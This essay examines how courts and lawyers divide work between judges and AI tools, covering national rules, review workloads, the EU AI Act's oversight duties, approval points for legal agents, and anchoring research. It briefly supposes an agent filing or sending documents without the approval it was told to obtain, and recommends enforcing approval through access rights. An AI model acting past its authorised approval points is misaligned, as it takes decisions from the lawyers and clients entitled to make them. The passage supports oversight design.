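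The High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat went at least as far in April 2026, when it prohibited AI for judicial reasoning, drafting orders, preparing judgments and considering bail or sentence, as ThePrint's *Gujarat HC bars AI use in decision-making, judgment drafting* (2026) reports. The court still allows limited use for research and administration, according to National Herald's *Gujarat HC bars AI from judicial decision-making, drafting of orders and judgments*. Not all of the administrative uses are trivial. According to LiveLaw's *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making*, AI may suggest how to distribute cases among judges, provided that the suggestions rest only on anonymised data about matters such as complexity and workload.

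Two months later, a committee of India's Supreme Court published a much more welcoming draft for the whole country, *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026). It would create a presumption in favour of responsible adoption, and one regulation is titled "Innovation over Restraint". Bar and Bench's *Lawyers can use AI if...Supreme Court releases draft regulations* reports that the draft permits AI-assisted research, drafting and translation but does not let AI decide cases or predict bail outcomes. An officer who relied on AI could not blame a hallucination or an opaque system for a bad decision. She could, however, skip checking an output if she recorded her reasons in writing, which the English position statement would not allow. The draft was open for comment in June. Each High Court's chief justice would choose when it took effect in that court's territory,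 so Gujarat would not have to relax its ban at once.

The US National Center for State Courts advises state courts but cannot bind them. Its *Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools in Legal Practice* (2025) sorts uses into four levels of risk and matches supervision to the level. Minimal-risk uses, such as retrieving data from routine filings, need only general supervision. Moderate-risk uses, such as research on a reliable platform, need a person to verify the content. High-risk uses, such as drafting an opinion or predicting reoffending, need a person to actively review and revise the output and make the final decision. The fourth level, unacceptable risk, includes assessing a witness's credibility and automating decisions about housing, family relations or incarceration.

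These grades can change quickly. The February version of the Thomson Reuters Institute/National Center for State Courts AI Policy Consortium's *Principles and Practices for Using AI Responsibly and Effectively in Courts* (2025) rated drafting an opinion a moderate risk, the same as research. By August, the grade had risen to high. A court that copied the February version into its own policy would still require the lighter check for draft opinions.

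The table shows how each rule treats each step. A dash means that the rule, or the press account of it, does not clearly cover the step. Signing is left out because it belongs to the judge everywhere.

| Step | England and Wales | Quebec | Gujarat | India (draft) | US National Center |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Yes, as administration | Some administrative work | Yes | Yes | Minimal risk |
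| Summary of the file | Yes, but the judge must read the documents | – | – | – | Minimal to moderate risk |
| Legal research | Not recommended | Only to locate information in specified sources | Limited | Yes | Moderate risk |
| Characterising facts | AI may not displace the judge | No | No | Advisory only | High risk |
| Evidence and credibility | AI may not displace the judge | No | No | Advisory only | Unacceptable for credibility |
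| Outcome | No | No | No | AI may not decide | High risk to suggest, unacceptable to automate |
| Reasons | – | No | No | Help with drafting | High risk |
| Editing | – | Only the judge's own text | – | Help with drafting | Minimal risk for spellcheck |

The sharpest disagreement is about using AI to write judges' reasons. A judge who has already decided, and knows why, can save hours by letting a tool turn her notes into paragraphs, and the parties get their judgment sooner. But she no longer tests her decision by trying to write it down. Judges who review other people's AI-written reasons have also been unsympathetic. Sara Blake (2026) reports in *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision* that when the Quebec Superior Court set aside a labour arbitrator's AI-assisted decision, it was concerned about invented references and about whether rigid programmed logic is compatible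 with discretion. Better checking could address the first concern, but the second would count against AI-written reasons even if every reference were genuine. However, "rigid" is an odd description of language models, which can be used to argue either side of most questions.

### A lawyer's advice to a client

Advising a client can be divided into tasks in much the same way. The tenant's lawyer interviews her, gathers the documents, researches the law, works out how it applies to the facts, estimates her chances, recommends whether to fight or settle, and writes up the advice. The tenant then decides which to do.

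Lawyers should probably be slowest to hand over the client interview. If an intake chatbot asks a tenant whether she notified her landlord of the defect, she may think this means a formal letter and honestly answer no. An experienced lawyer would ask whether she had ever told him her home was cold. A chatbot could ask this too, but only if someone who knows housing law had thought of the question. Litigators can delegate research and drafting more safely than judges can, because an opponent will look for the mistakes. No opponent reads a private letter advising a client to settle, so a fact missed there may never come to light.

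Courts mostly regulate lawyers by holding them responsible for what they file. Under the English guidance, a lawyer who uses AI responsibly has no general duty to mention it, although this depends on context. India's draft would require lawyers to tell the court when they use AI to prepare pleadings or evidence. The case for disclosure is stronger for evidence than for legal argument, because an argument is no worse for having come from a machine, but a tool that turns a witness's "I think he saw it" into "he was aware of it" has changed the evidence. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) reports that the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, has recommended declarations of AI use for witness statements and expert reports.

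### The right person at each decision point

Most of these rules require a "human in the loop", but few specify which human. Suppose a law clerk writes a memo from an AI summary of the eviction file, and the judge reads only the memo. Two people have been in the loop, but the judge has not seen the January message or anything that would lead her to it.

*Augmenting justice* (Butler, 2025) describes a proposal for this problem from Scott Schlegel, a judge on Louisiana's Fifth Circuit Court of Appeal. He proposes that a court should identify the points in its workflow where human judgement is critical and assign each one to the appropriate judge or trained member of staff. In the eviction case, a clerk could check the rent calculation and a qualified interpreter could check a translated message, but only the judge should decide whether the message counted as notice.

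*AI in Chambers* (Schlegel, 2025) sets out a ten-phase workflow written with appeals in mind. In the first phase, the chambers works without AI. It reviews the briefs and the record, identifies the errors that the appellant alleges, does preliminary research and settles the direction of the review. An AI tool then prepares a "neutral" memo on the facts, arguments and history of the case, with no conclusions. Next, the user tests the tool on the case by asking for the strongest argument for the ruling under appeal, then the best counterargument, and then the facts that one party emphasises and the other ignores. The chambers records any errors to learn where the tool is weak.

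Drafting begins only in the fifth phase, after the court has chosen its position. The template prompt is for a disposition granting or denying relief "for the following reasons", followed by a blank that the judge fills in. The tool then adjusts the tone and reviews the draft for overstatement, and a person checks every citation and factual assertion. The last two phases are a monthly review, which includes comparing AI-assisted decisions with traditional ones, and a shared library of prompts that worked.

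How much the judge delegates depends on what she writes in that blank. If she writes that the January message gave the landlord notice because any reasonable person would have asked about the heating, the tool is putting her reasoning into paragraphs. If she writes only "the tenant had a good defence", the tool has to supply the reasons, and she has slipped into substantive delegation. One of Schlegel's sample prompts comes close to this by asking the tool to "expand factual basis for clarity" when a draft is too conclusory. The tool may then add facts that support the result but played no part in the judge's decision, and readers of the judgment could not tell.

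Schlegel describes the framework as one judge's evolving approach and gives no data on how much time it saves or how many errors it prevents. Because the first phase requires someone to read the briefs and the record, most of the time saved must come from writing. Schlegel's warning that commercial tools might struggle with large records is dated, since models have improved considerably since September 2025. His instruction not to rely on AI to interpret controlling precedent does not depend on how good the models are, because it concerns whose interpretation the parties are entitled to.

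### Whether summaries and research are neutral

Courts tend to start with summaries because these do not seem to affect the decision. The English judiciary's pilots began with lower-risk uses, including summaries, chronologies and document analysis. HMCTS (2026), which runs the courts of England and Wales, lists case summarisation and AI search among the uses it is exploring. In *Chambers Guidance*, Craig Ball and Lynne Liberato count summaries of long records and outlines of bench memos among the suitable uses.

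The English guidance recommends using AI for summaries and warns against using it for research, but not every court agrees that summaries are the safe place to start. Before the joint guidelines, the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial intelligence governance framework* (2025) set up a pilot in which judges could ask AI agents to translate, help with terminology and do a form of research, finding references in legislation and internal documents. The court configured the agents to decline requests to summarise large texts, interpret texts or draft any part of a judgment. Twenty-two volunteer judges, about 11% of the court, took part between December 2025 and March 2026, according to the court's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026).

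Part of the explanation is technical. The English guidance concerns public chatbots, which often rely on American and outdated legal material. The tools that English judges may now use must have web access disabled, so they are suited to working on a file but poor at finding new law. The Quebec agents drew mainly on statutes and documents that the court had prepared for them. Errors are also easier for a judge to discover in legal research than in a summary. She can look up a case and find that it does not exist, but she has to go back to the file to discover what a summary has left out.

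Consider two summaries of the 60 pages of messages:

- "The parties discussed parking, rent and a late payment. The tenant did not request any repair."
- "In January the tenant told the landlord that the home was freezing and that her baby was sleeping in a coat. He did not respond to this."

Every sentence in both summaries is true, so a judge who checked them against the file would find no errors. But she would probably lean towards the landlord after reading the first and towards the tenant after reading the second. To choose between them, the summariser needs a view on whether informal complaints matter, which is the legal question in the case.

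Research has the same difficulty. A good tool returns the law on arrears if the judge's clerk asks when a landlord may evict for unpaid rent, and the law on repairs if he asks when a tenant may withhold rent. Both answers can be complete and correct, but the clerk has already characterised the case by choosing his question. Translation can also shift from background support to something close to a decision, as Thomson Reuters notes in discussing a risk framework like the National Center's. Translating a finished judgment into French is language work, but if the tenant had written in Spanish, a translator choosing between "it's cold" and "there's no heat" would be shaping the evidence.

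Iris van Domselaar and Isabella Banks, of the University of Amsterdam, give this worry a philosophical basis. The abstract of their article appears in Legal Theory Blog's *van Domselaar & Banks on Loss of Judicial Sight* (2026). They argue that debate about AI in the courts has concentrated on discretion, the judge's freedom to choose, and neglected what they call judicial perception, her capacity to register the salient facts of a case and give them their proper value. Perception comes first, because a judge who never notices the baby's coat cannot weigh it, however free she is to decide the case.

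They develop the argument through three hypothetical cases, each with judges using a different AI tool to help with part of a decision. They consider how the tools might improve perception, but conclude that the tools are more likely to steer attention away from the particulars of each case, distort what the judge sees, or entrench a bias she already has. If this happened across a judiciary over many years, they expect that judges would lose some of their ability to notice what matters, a form of deskilling that reviewers rarely discuss. They also expect that the public would see procedures as less fair and that the law would lose some of its ethical meaning.

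Hypothetical cases can show how a tool might do this, but not how often it happens or that it is more common than the opposite, so "more likely" is a prediction. An obvious objection is that judges have never seen cases unfiltered. Clerks write memos, parties' briefs arrange the facts to suit each side, and publishers put headnotes, short summaries of the legal points, at the top of reported cases. If none of this has ruined judicial perception, it is unclear why an AI summary would. Thomson Reuters' *From bot to bench* already gives some judges a version of this comparison as practical advice, in the form of a "bright line test": "If a clerk can't do it, AI can't do it".

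The test is sensible, but it does not show that AI may do whatever a clerk may do. Opposing briefs openly argue for different outcomes, so the judge can use each to correct the other. A clerk's memo is closer to an AI summary, but the judge knows the clerk, can ask what he left out and why, and will learn over a year what he tends to omit, such as photographs. Headnotes are the best comparison, since one publisher's choices reach every reader, and lawyers learn to read the case before relying on a headnote.

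The more important difference is that one tool's omissions, like a single AI judge's errors, can recur in every court. Suppose that 1,000 tenants this year have an informal complaint buried in their files. Human clerks, with their varied habits, might miss 150 of these complaints, more or less at random. A single tool used in every court might miss only 100, but all 100 could come from tenants who write in slang or in a second language. Those tenants would be worse off even though the courts made fewer mistakes overall. A court that uses such a tool needs to test it on files like theirs, because an average accuracy figure would hide the problem.

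A tool can also help a judge notice more. Boredom will not make it miss something on page 87, and Schlegel's prompt about facts that one side emphasises and the other ignores would be a good way to find the January message. Van Domselaar and Banks may therefore be right about a tool that gives the judge a two-page summary but wrong about one that gives her a list of places to look in the file. The order in which the judge and the tool work also matters here.

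Some courts have tried to solve the problem by requiring judges to read the documents themselves. Under the English guidance, judges must always do so. The Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, reminds judges that AI assistance is no substitute for reading or hearing the evidence and submissions, according to Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia's Supreme Court of Victoria*. This is the right safeguard, but it removes much of the reason for having the summary. Judges who read all 140 pages can still use it to find their way around the file, or to refresh their memory when they write the judgment three weeks later. But a judge with 30 evictions listed for one morning will be tempted to read only the summary, and her signature won't show whether she read the documents.

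### The eviction case under two rules

Quebec's joint guidelines are the strictest of the five in most respects. The National Center's levels are the most permissive of those that expressly address using a tool to draft the opinion. We can imagine the same judge deciding the eviction case under each, with illustrative times.

Under the Quebec guidelines, staff may use AI for some administrative work, and the judge may ask a tool to find the section on withheld rent in the housing statute. She does the rest herself. She spends three hours reading the file and finds the January message on page 87. At the hearing she disbelieves the landlord, who had replied to the part of the same message about parking. She decides that telling the landlord in January that a baby was sleeping in a coat was enough notice of the heating problem, and she dismisses the claim. She spends two more hours writing her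 reasons. The guidelines do not allow her to paste the draft into an AI tool, even to correct the grammar.

Under the National Center's levels, a tool can take the rent figures from the ledger (minimal risk), summarise the messages and find the cases on notice (moderate risk), and draft an opinion (high risk). Suppose the draft concludes that the landlord had no notice because the tenant never requested a repair. The judge confirms that the cited cases exist and support the points they are cited for, that the arrears come to $3,600 and that the file contains no request for a repair. She signs after an hour, and the tenant loses her home. If the judge had opened the messages, as the required "meaningful human review" surely implies, she might well have reached the same result as her counterpart in Quebec. The levels allow both ways of working, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which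 one the judge had used.

The National Center's text might rule out this draft. It bars automated decisions about housing even with a human in the loop, and it classes any use as unacceptable if "even an initial draft or assessment" could improperly influence the final decision, perhaps subconsciously. Read literally, that clause would make most high-risk uses unacceptable, because almost any first draft of an opinion could have such an influence. A court that adopts the levels should say how it reads the clause. For evictions, a workable reading would bar tools from drafting anything on a disputed point until the judge has decided that point and noted why.

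But under the strict rule, ten cases like this one would take the Quebec judge 50 hours, not counting the hearings. If she has one week for them, she will start to skim, and a tired judge can miss page 87 as easily as a tool can. If she reads everything, other tenants, some of them without heating, will wait longer for a hearing.

A better division for this case would use the tool mainly to search. The judge asks it for every message that mentions heat, cold or repairs, and reads those messages along with the surrounding exchanges. The tool adds up the rent and drafts the procedural history. She decides whether the January message was notice, and writes that part of the reasons herself. Quebec's permission to locate information in specified sources seems to cover the search, but the province's confidentiality rules may prevent her from uploading the messages until the courts have an approved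 tool.

This works because the tenant raised the problem with the heating in her defence, so the judge knew what to look for. If she had come to court without a lawyer and said only that she was sorry about the rent, nobody would have thought to search the messages for mentions of the cold. Someone would have had to read the messages, or ask a tool to read them, to check whether she had a defence she did not know about.

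## Giving the human reviewer real power to decide

A court can divide the work in the eviction case sensibly and still leave the judge without control. Suppose its policy lets a tool search the messages and draft the procedural history, and rightly reserves for her the question whether the January message was notice. The policy still does not settle whether she can open the messages, how much time she has, or what happens to her if she rejects a draft. Her signature will not show any of these things either. Organisations outside the courts have similar trouble showing that anyone is in control. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams that must document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough.

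### What a reviewer needs

The reviewer needs authority to depart from the tool's output without asking permission. Few courts would deny a judge this authority in writing, but the software's design can remove it in practice. If approving the output takes one click but rejecting it sends the case to a supervisor, the supervisor has the authority. A tribunal clerk also lacks this authority if they may correct the figures in a draft but not change its result.

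She also needs the underlying sources. She clearly lacks them if she receives a draft and a summary but has no permission to open the tenant's messages. A less obvious problem arises when she may open the messages but needs 20 minutes to find the right one. The default judgment tool described earlier addresses this by quoting the filing beside each point. A risk score is harder to check, because a judge who sees only "7 out of 10" cannot tell whether the score already accounts for the defendant's new job.

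An institution can reduce the time a reviewer has for each case without changing any rule, by sending her more cases. One sign of this is that she spends the same time on each file whatever its length, so that a 12-page claim and a 140-page claim both get ten minutes.

A competent reviewer knows enough law to notice when a draft is wrong, and enough about the tool to guess where it is likely to be wrong. If a tenant asks why her complaint did not count and the reviewer can only read out the draft's own reasons, the reviewer may not know enough law. If the reviewer spends her ten minutes confirming that the cited cases exist, which the tool now usually gets right, and never looks for documents it ignored, she may not know enough about the tool.

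Overriding the tool must not cause a reviewer more trouble than following it. Even without a formal penalty, she might have to fill in an extra form, miss a target for closed cases, or know that a mistake made against the tool's advice will look worse than one made following it. Suppose a wrong override would cause her five times as much trouble as a wrong approval. If she cared only about avoiding trouble, she would override only when she was more than five-sixths (about 83%) sure that the tool was wrong. If she were 70% sure, she would approve the draft. Her employer might then take the high rate of agreement as evidence that the tool works very well.

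Finally, someone must be able to find out later who decided what. A log that shows only "approved, 14:32" is not enough. A useful record includes the tool's draft, the reviewer's changes and a line or two in her own words on each disputed point. Judges can fairly object to much more detailed logging. If court managers could see which pages a judge opened and for how long, they could use the record to put pressure on her, which would weaken the independence it is meant to protect. A court could address this objection by denying managers access to detailed logs and opening them only for an appeal or a complaint.

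### How many drafts one person can check

Suppose a tribunal gives one judge 40 AI-drafted decisions to review in a seven-hour day. If she takes no breaks, she has 10.5 minutes for each. If she needs 25 minutes to read the main documents, look for anything the draft ignored and confirm the law, she can properly check about 17 of the 40.

The tribunal could hire more judges, since 40 proper checks take 1,000 minutes, or a day's work for about 2.4 people. Or it could accept 17 decisions a day from one judge. If writing a decision from scratch takes an hour, a judge without the tool finishes seven a day, so the tool still more than doubles her output. The plan to produce 40 was based on the time saved on drafting and left out most of the time needed for checking.

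As a compromise, the judge could spend five minutes on each routine case and 25 on each of the others. She could then check 29 cases briefly and 11 fully (29 × 5 + 11 × 25 = 420 minutes). This works only if someone can tell which cases are routine before reading them, and the eviction case looked routine until someone read the messages. If the tool sorts the cases, any that it misclassifies as routine will get only the five-minute check, when the judge is least likely to find the mistake.

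She could also check 17 drafts at random in full and sign the rest unread. If four of the 40 drafts contained serious errors, and a full check always found them, she would catch 1.7 of the four on average and sign the other 2.3. Random checks are a good way to learn how often a tool goes wrong, but 23 parties would receive a decision that no person had made.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these conditions legal duties. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific requirements, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

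The Act's oversight duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. Recital 61, in the Act's preamble, gives bias, error and opacity as the reasons for this classification. The category also covers similar uses in arbitration and other alternatives to court, but not a law firm's own research assistant, because the firm is not working on the court's behalf.

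The European Commission's *Article 6* exempts a system in this category from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. These exemptions never apply to a system that profiles people, so a typical risk assessment tool cannot use them.

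The European Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). The guidelines will not be binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard regards them as a strong indication of how the Commission will apply the Act. The table draws on the examples in the Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*.

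| What the court uses AI for | Status under the draft |
|---|---|
| Drafting a judgment or its reasons | High-risk |
| Drafting small-claims decisions from templates | High-risk |
| Analysing the facts to select precedents and suggest how they apply | High-risk |
| Sorting new claims by type | Exempt, unless the tool also recommends whether a claim is admissible |
| Proofreading a judgment that the judge has written | Exempt |
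| Listing factual points that a judge's finished draft does not address | Exempt, if the tool does not suggest answers |
| Searching and summarising published case law | Exempt |
| Searching the evidence or building a chronology | Outside the category |
| Transcribing a hearing | Outside the category |
| Assigning cases by workload or specialisation | Outside the category |

A vendor cannot avoid high-risk status by dividing a product into harmless parts. If a system extracts the facts of a claim, finds similar decisions and suggests text for the judgment, the Commission would assess these functions together, even though extracting the facts might be exempt on its own.

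The treatment of chronologies is the weakest part of the draft. The Commission assumes that a tool can build one "without analysing, evaluating or drawing conclusions" from the evidence. But building a chronology involves choosing what to include, just as writing a summary does, and describing the January exchange as a "dispute about parking" is already a conclusion. A judge should check such a chronology as carefully as the output of a tool in the high-risk group.

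For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, usually the company that makes the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
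- stop the system safely.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer, here the court, has a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The two articles cover authority and competence fairly well. Neither specifies how much time a reviewer should have or expressly protects her from being penalised for an override, although a court could reasonably read "support" to include both. The rule on automation bias is also modest. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that it divides responsibility unevenly, since the provider must enable awareness of the bias while the deployer controls much of the setting in which people work. A judge with 40 drafts may know about the bias and still lack the extra 15 minutes she needs for each. Awareness is also harder to inspect than the presence of a stop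 button, because ordinary compliance tests cannot easily show that a reviewer is still alert at her thirty-fifth draft.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for court systems to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A court that installs a drafting tool in early 2027 and never significantly changes it could therefore have more than three years to comply.

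Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, the one on quality management. Courts that want practical help sooner can look at the guideline on human oversight from AESIA, Spain's AI regulator.

The 2026 regulation also softened a duty that applies to AI systems of every risk level. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, but now they only have to take measures to support the development of that literacy. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (Gültekin-Várkonyi, 2025) treated the earlier requirement as a way for courts and law firms to deal with over-reliance. The stricter competence requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems remains.

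### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is already in force, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

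The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, because an organisation could add a person who approves everything. European data protection authorities partly closed it in guidelines they endorsed in 2018, which require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) addressed a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA ruling.

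SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman known as OQ asked SCHUFA for the information it held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions. The German court found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU held that a score with such a "determining role" is itself an automated decision, and so is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. If the score had not counted as a decision, OQ could not have obtained a proper explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have owed her one and the bank would not have known how the score was produced.

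The ruling could reach legal tools as well. Suppose a private company scores tenants' ability to pay their arrears, and a housing tribunal gives extra time only to those who score above 60. If the tribunal's members almost never depart from this, a tenant could argue that the company has made the decision, even though a member signed it. (Criminal courts fall under a separate EU directive with a similar rule.)

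Such an argument would depend heavily on the facts. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, explains that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how banks behaved and set no percentage above which a score becomes a decision. Frequent agreement alone does not show heavy reliance. If a score is usually right, members who study every file and reach their own view will also agree with it most of the time. A tribunal needs evidence of how its members work, as well as how often they depart from the score.

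The Commission has also proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that under the proposal the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, the member states dropped the change from a later draft.

The SCHUFA ruling depended on how much weight people gave to an output, while Colombia's Constitutional Court, in ruling T-323 of 2024, considered when a judge had used ChatGPT. The judge, in Cartagena, was deciding whether an autistic child's health insurer could charge fees for the child's therapy. He put questions to ChatGPT and included the answers in his judgment. The Constitutional Court found no breach of due process because he had used ChatGPT after reaching and justifying his decision, so the tool had not replaced him. But the court also stressed that judges must be open about such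 use and verify the answers, and it called for guidelines for the country's judiciary.

The principle is sound, but the order of paragraphs in a judgment is weak evidence of the order in which the judge reasoned. A judge who asked ChatGPT first could have written the same text. If a judgment's lawfulness depends on that order, judges should make a short dated note of their view before they open the tool.

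### What lawyers owe their clients

A lawyer who reviews AI output has professional duties that overlap with these conditions. The main US guidance is Formal Opinion 512, which the ethics committee of the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in July 2024. It requires a "reasonable understanding" of the AI a lawyer uses, according to the law firm Foley. She may have this understanding herself or rely on someone else's expertise, and she must keep up as the technology changes. Another person's expertise can help her understand the tool, but it can't replace the legal skill she needs to check its output.

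Lawyers must also supervise AI tools and remain accountable for the work, according to a summary of the opinion on The Tech-Savvy Lawyer, a practitioner's blog. Partners are responsible for the people under them as well. If a partner gives an associate 40 AI-reviewed contracts to check by the evening, and the associate misses an obvious mistake in one, the partner's schedule partly explains why.

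The blog advises lawyers to get clients' consent to use AI, especially with sensitive data. The opinion itself is narrower, requiring informed consent before a lawyer enters a client's information into a tool that learns from what users type. A standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. The lawyer must also consult the client if the tool's output will influence a significant decision in the case. So she doesn't need to ask before using a secure tool to tidy a letter, but she should tell the tenant if an AI tool's prediction is her main reason for advising a settlement.

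The ABA committee expected its general guidance to need updating as the technology changed, according to the professional-conduct site 2Civility. The examples in the guidance mostly concern tools that produce text for a lawyer to read. An agent can also act on that text, which makes the moment of approval more important.

### Where an agent must stop

An agent should stop before any step that other people will rely on or that the client cannot easily take back. A lawyer can withdraw a motion, but her opponent will already have read it. She also cannot undo the disclosure if the agent mistakenly attaches a confidential memo to an email to a landlord's lawyer.

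| Before the agent | Who approves | What that person should see |
|---|---|---|
| Files a document | The lawyer responsible for the case | The final text, the cited passages, and the relevant cases the agent found but left out |
| Sends anything outside the firm | A lawyer working on the case | The exact message, attachments and recipients |
| Agrees to a settlement or contract | The client, with the lawyer's advice | The full terms and what the client gives up |

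The client appears in the last row because, under US professional rules, she decides whether to settle. A lawyer who approves an agent's offer without asking the client has kept control of the agent but made the client's decision for her.

In *The role of humans*, Butler wants to keep agents out of the final part of litigation. That is a reasonable minimum, but human review at the end comes too late for some mistakes. If an agent spends the night researching the wrong question, the lawyer will see only a polished motion the next morning. Reviewing the agent's proposed research questions before it starts work would take her five minutes.

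Frequent approval requests can weaken human review. If an agent asks permission for each of 60 searches, the reviewer will soon approve them without reading, and may do the same when the agent asks to file. A firm should require approval only for steps where a refusal would matter and let the agent do the rest.

The firm should also enforce the approval points through access rights, because an instruction such as "ask before filing" works only if the agent follows it. If the court's filing system requires the lawyer's own login and the agent does not have it, the agent cannot file a motion even if it misunderstands the instruction. The same applies to outgoing email and electronic signatures. An approval point can cause a missed deadline if the lawyer is asleep when the agent finishes, but the firm can avoid this by setting the agent's deadline a day early.

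The Commission's draft guidelines make it hard to claim that each step an agent takes for a court is harmless. According to the law firm Freshfields, a component can escape high-risk status only if it is genuinely separable, does procedural or preparatory work, and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

### Whether oversight rules make anyone safer

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that rules like these can do harm. Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they rest on an ability that people mostly do not have. His argument has roughly these steps:

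1. Some tools are too unreliable or too controversial for a public body to use alone.
2. Oversight policies allow the body to use them if a person supervises.
3. The evidence suggests that people are poor at noticing and correcting such tools' mistakes.
4. So the supervisor does not remove the original reason for concern.
5. Her presence nevertheless makes the tool look safe, and public bodies adopt tools they should have rejected.

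In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology. Elish developed the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight 447.

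The judge with 40 drafts could easily end up in that position. Suppose draft 27 overlooks a tenant's defence, the judge signs it after ten minutes, and the tenant loses her home. The vendor can point to its contract, which requires human review of every output, and the tribunal's managers to their policy, which reserves every decision for a judge. The judge is the only one who did anything visibly wrong, although the managers set the number of drafts.

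Blaming the human can still be fair. A lawyer who has a week and a legal database to check her citations, but files a brief full of fabricated ones, had real control and failed to use it. Elish's objection applies when an institution gives someone responsibility without the means to exercise it. The remedy is to hold whoever set the workload accountable too, which is another reason to record how many drafts a reviewer received and how much time she had.

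Green's third step is an empirical claim, and it may be less true of a judge with 25 minutes and the full file than of an official who sees only a score. Better conditions therefore partly answer him, but a reviewer who has them all may still miss what the tool missed. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly complains that too many people treat oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying once a person is looking.

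Before an institution adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using the tool at all and to show with evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve that justification. Green does not propose removing the human and letting the tool decide. His proposal moves the burden from the human reviewer to the people who chose the process, so it also answers much of Elish's objection.

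But courts do not demand such proof from their present arrangements, which let through the defective default judgments in Los Angeles. If a court had to prove that supervised AI catches every error, it might keep a system that catches fewer errors than supervised AI would. A fairer test would compare how many serious mistakes reviewers make with and without the tool, on the same kind of case and with the workload they will have in practice. Small courts could share the cost of such a trial, but they would have to give their reviewers the same conditions as well as the same software. If judges in the trial had 25 minutes for each draft, a good result would not justify giving other judges 10.5 minutes.

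## Choosing when and in what form the AI gives its help

The first thing a judge sees may change her decision, even if she has 25 minutes, the full file and complete freedom to reject the tool's output. The same model can show her a finished draft when she opens the case, or nothing until she has made up her mind. It can give her a recommendation, criticisms of her own draft, the best argument for each side, or only marks on the documents.

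### How a first number changes a sentence

The best evidence that order matters comes from experiments on sentencing. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reviews a series that Englich and her colleagues ran with German legal professionals. In one, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read a file about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand of either three or nine months on probation and were told that the number was random. They rated the demand as too low, too high or just right, then chose a sentence themselves. Those who had seen the nine-month demand gave higher sentences.

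Some participants in the first experiment might not have believed that the number was random, so the researchers had a group of junior lawyers produce it themselves by throwing dice loaded to give three or nine. Afterwards 79% of these lawyers said that the number was irrelevant to their decision, but those who had thrown the higher number still gave higher sentences. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), which reported both experiments, found that experience did not reduce the effect.

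Anchoring can have a large effect. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, describe judges who considered a sentencing demand of either 12 or 34 months for the same crime. Those who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost eight months longer, about a third of the difference between the two demands, even though they knew the demand came from a computer science student.

In Englich's preferred explanation, a judge deciding whether 34 months is too much first considers whether it could be right. That brings to mind the facts that would justify it, such as the defendant's use of force, and those facts are then the easiest to recall when she chooses her own sentence. To test this, the researchers asked people who had just thrown the dice to sort words into incriminating and exculpatory ones. Those with the high number sorted the incriminating words faster than those with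 the low number. The explanation also suggests why experience doesn't protect judges, since an experienced judge can think of at least as many facts that fit the number. Experts in criminal law were more confident in their sentences than other participants were, but their confidence was unrelated to how much the number had influenced them.

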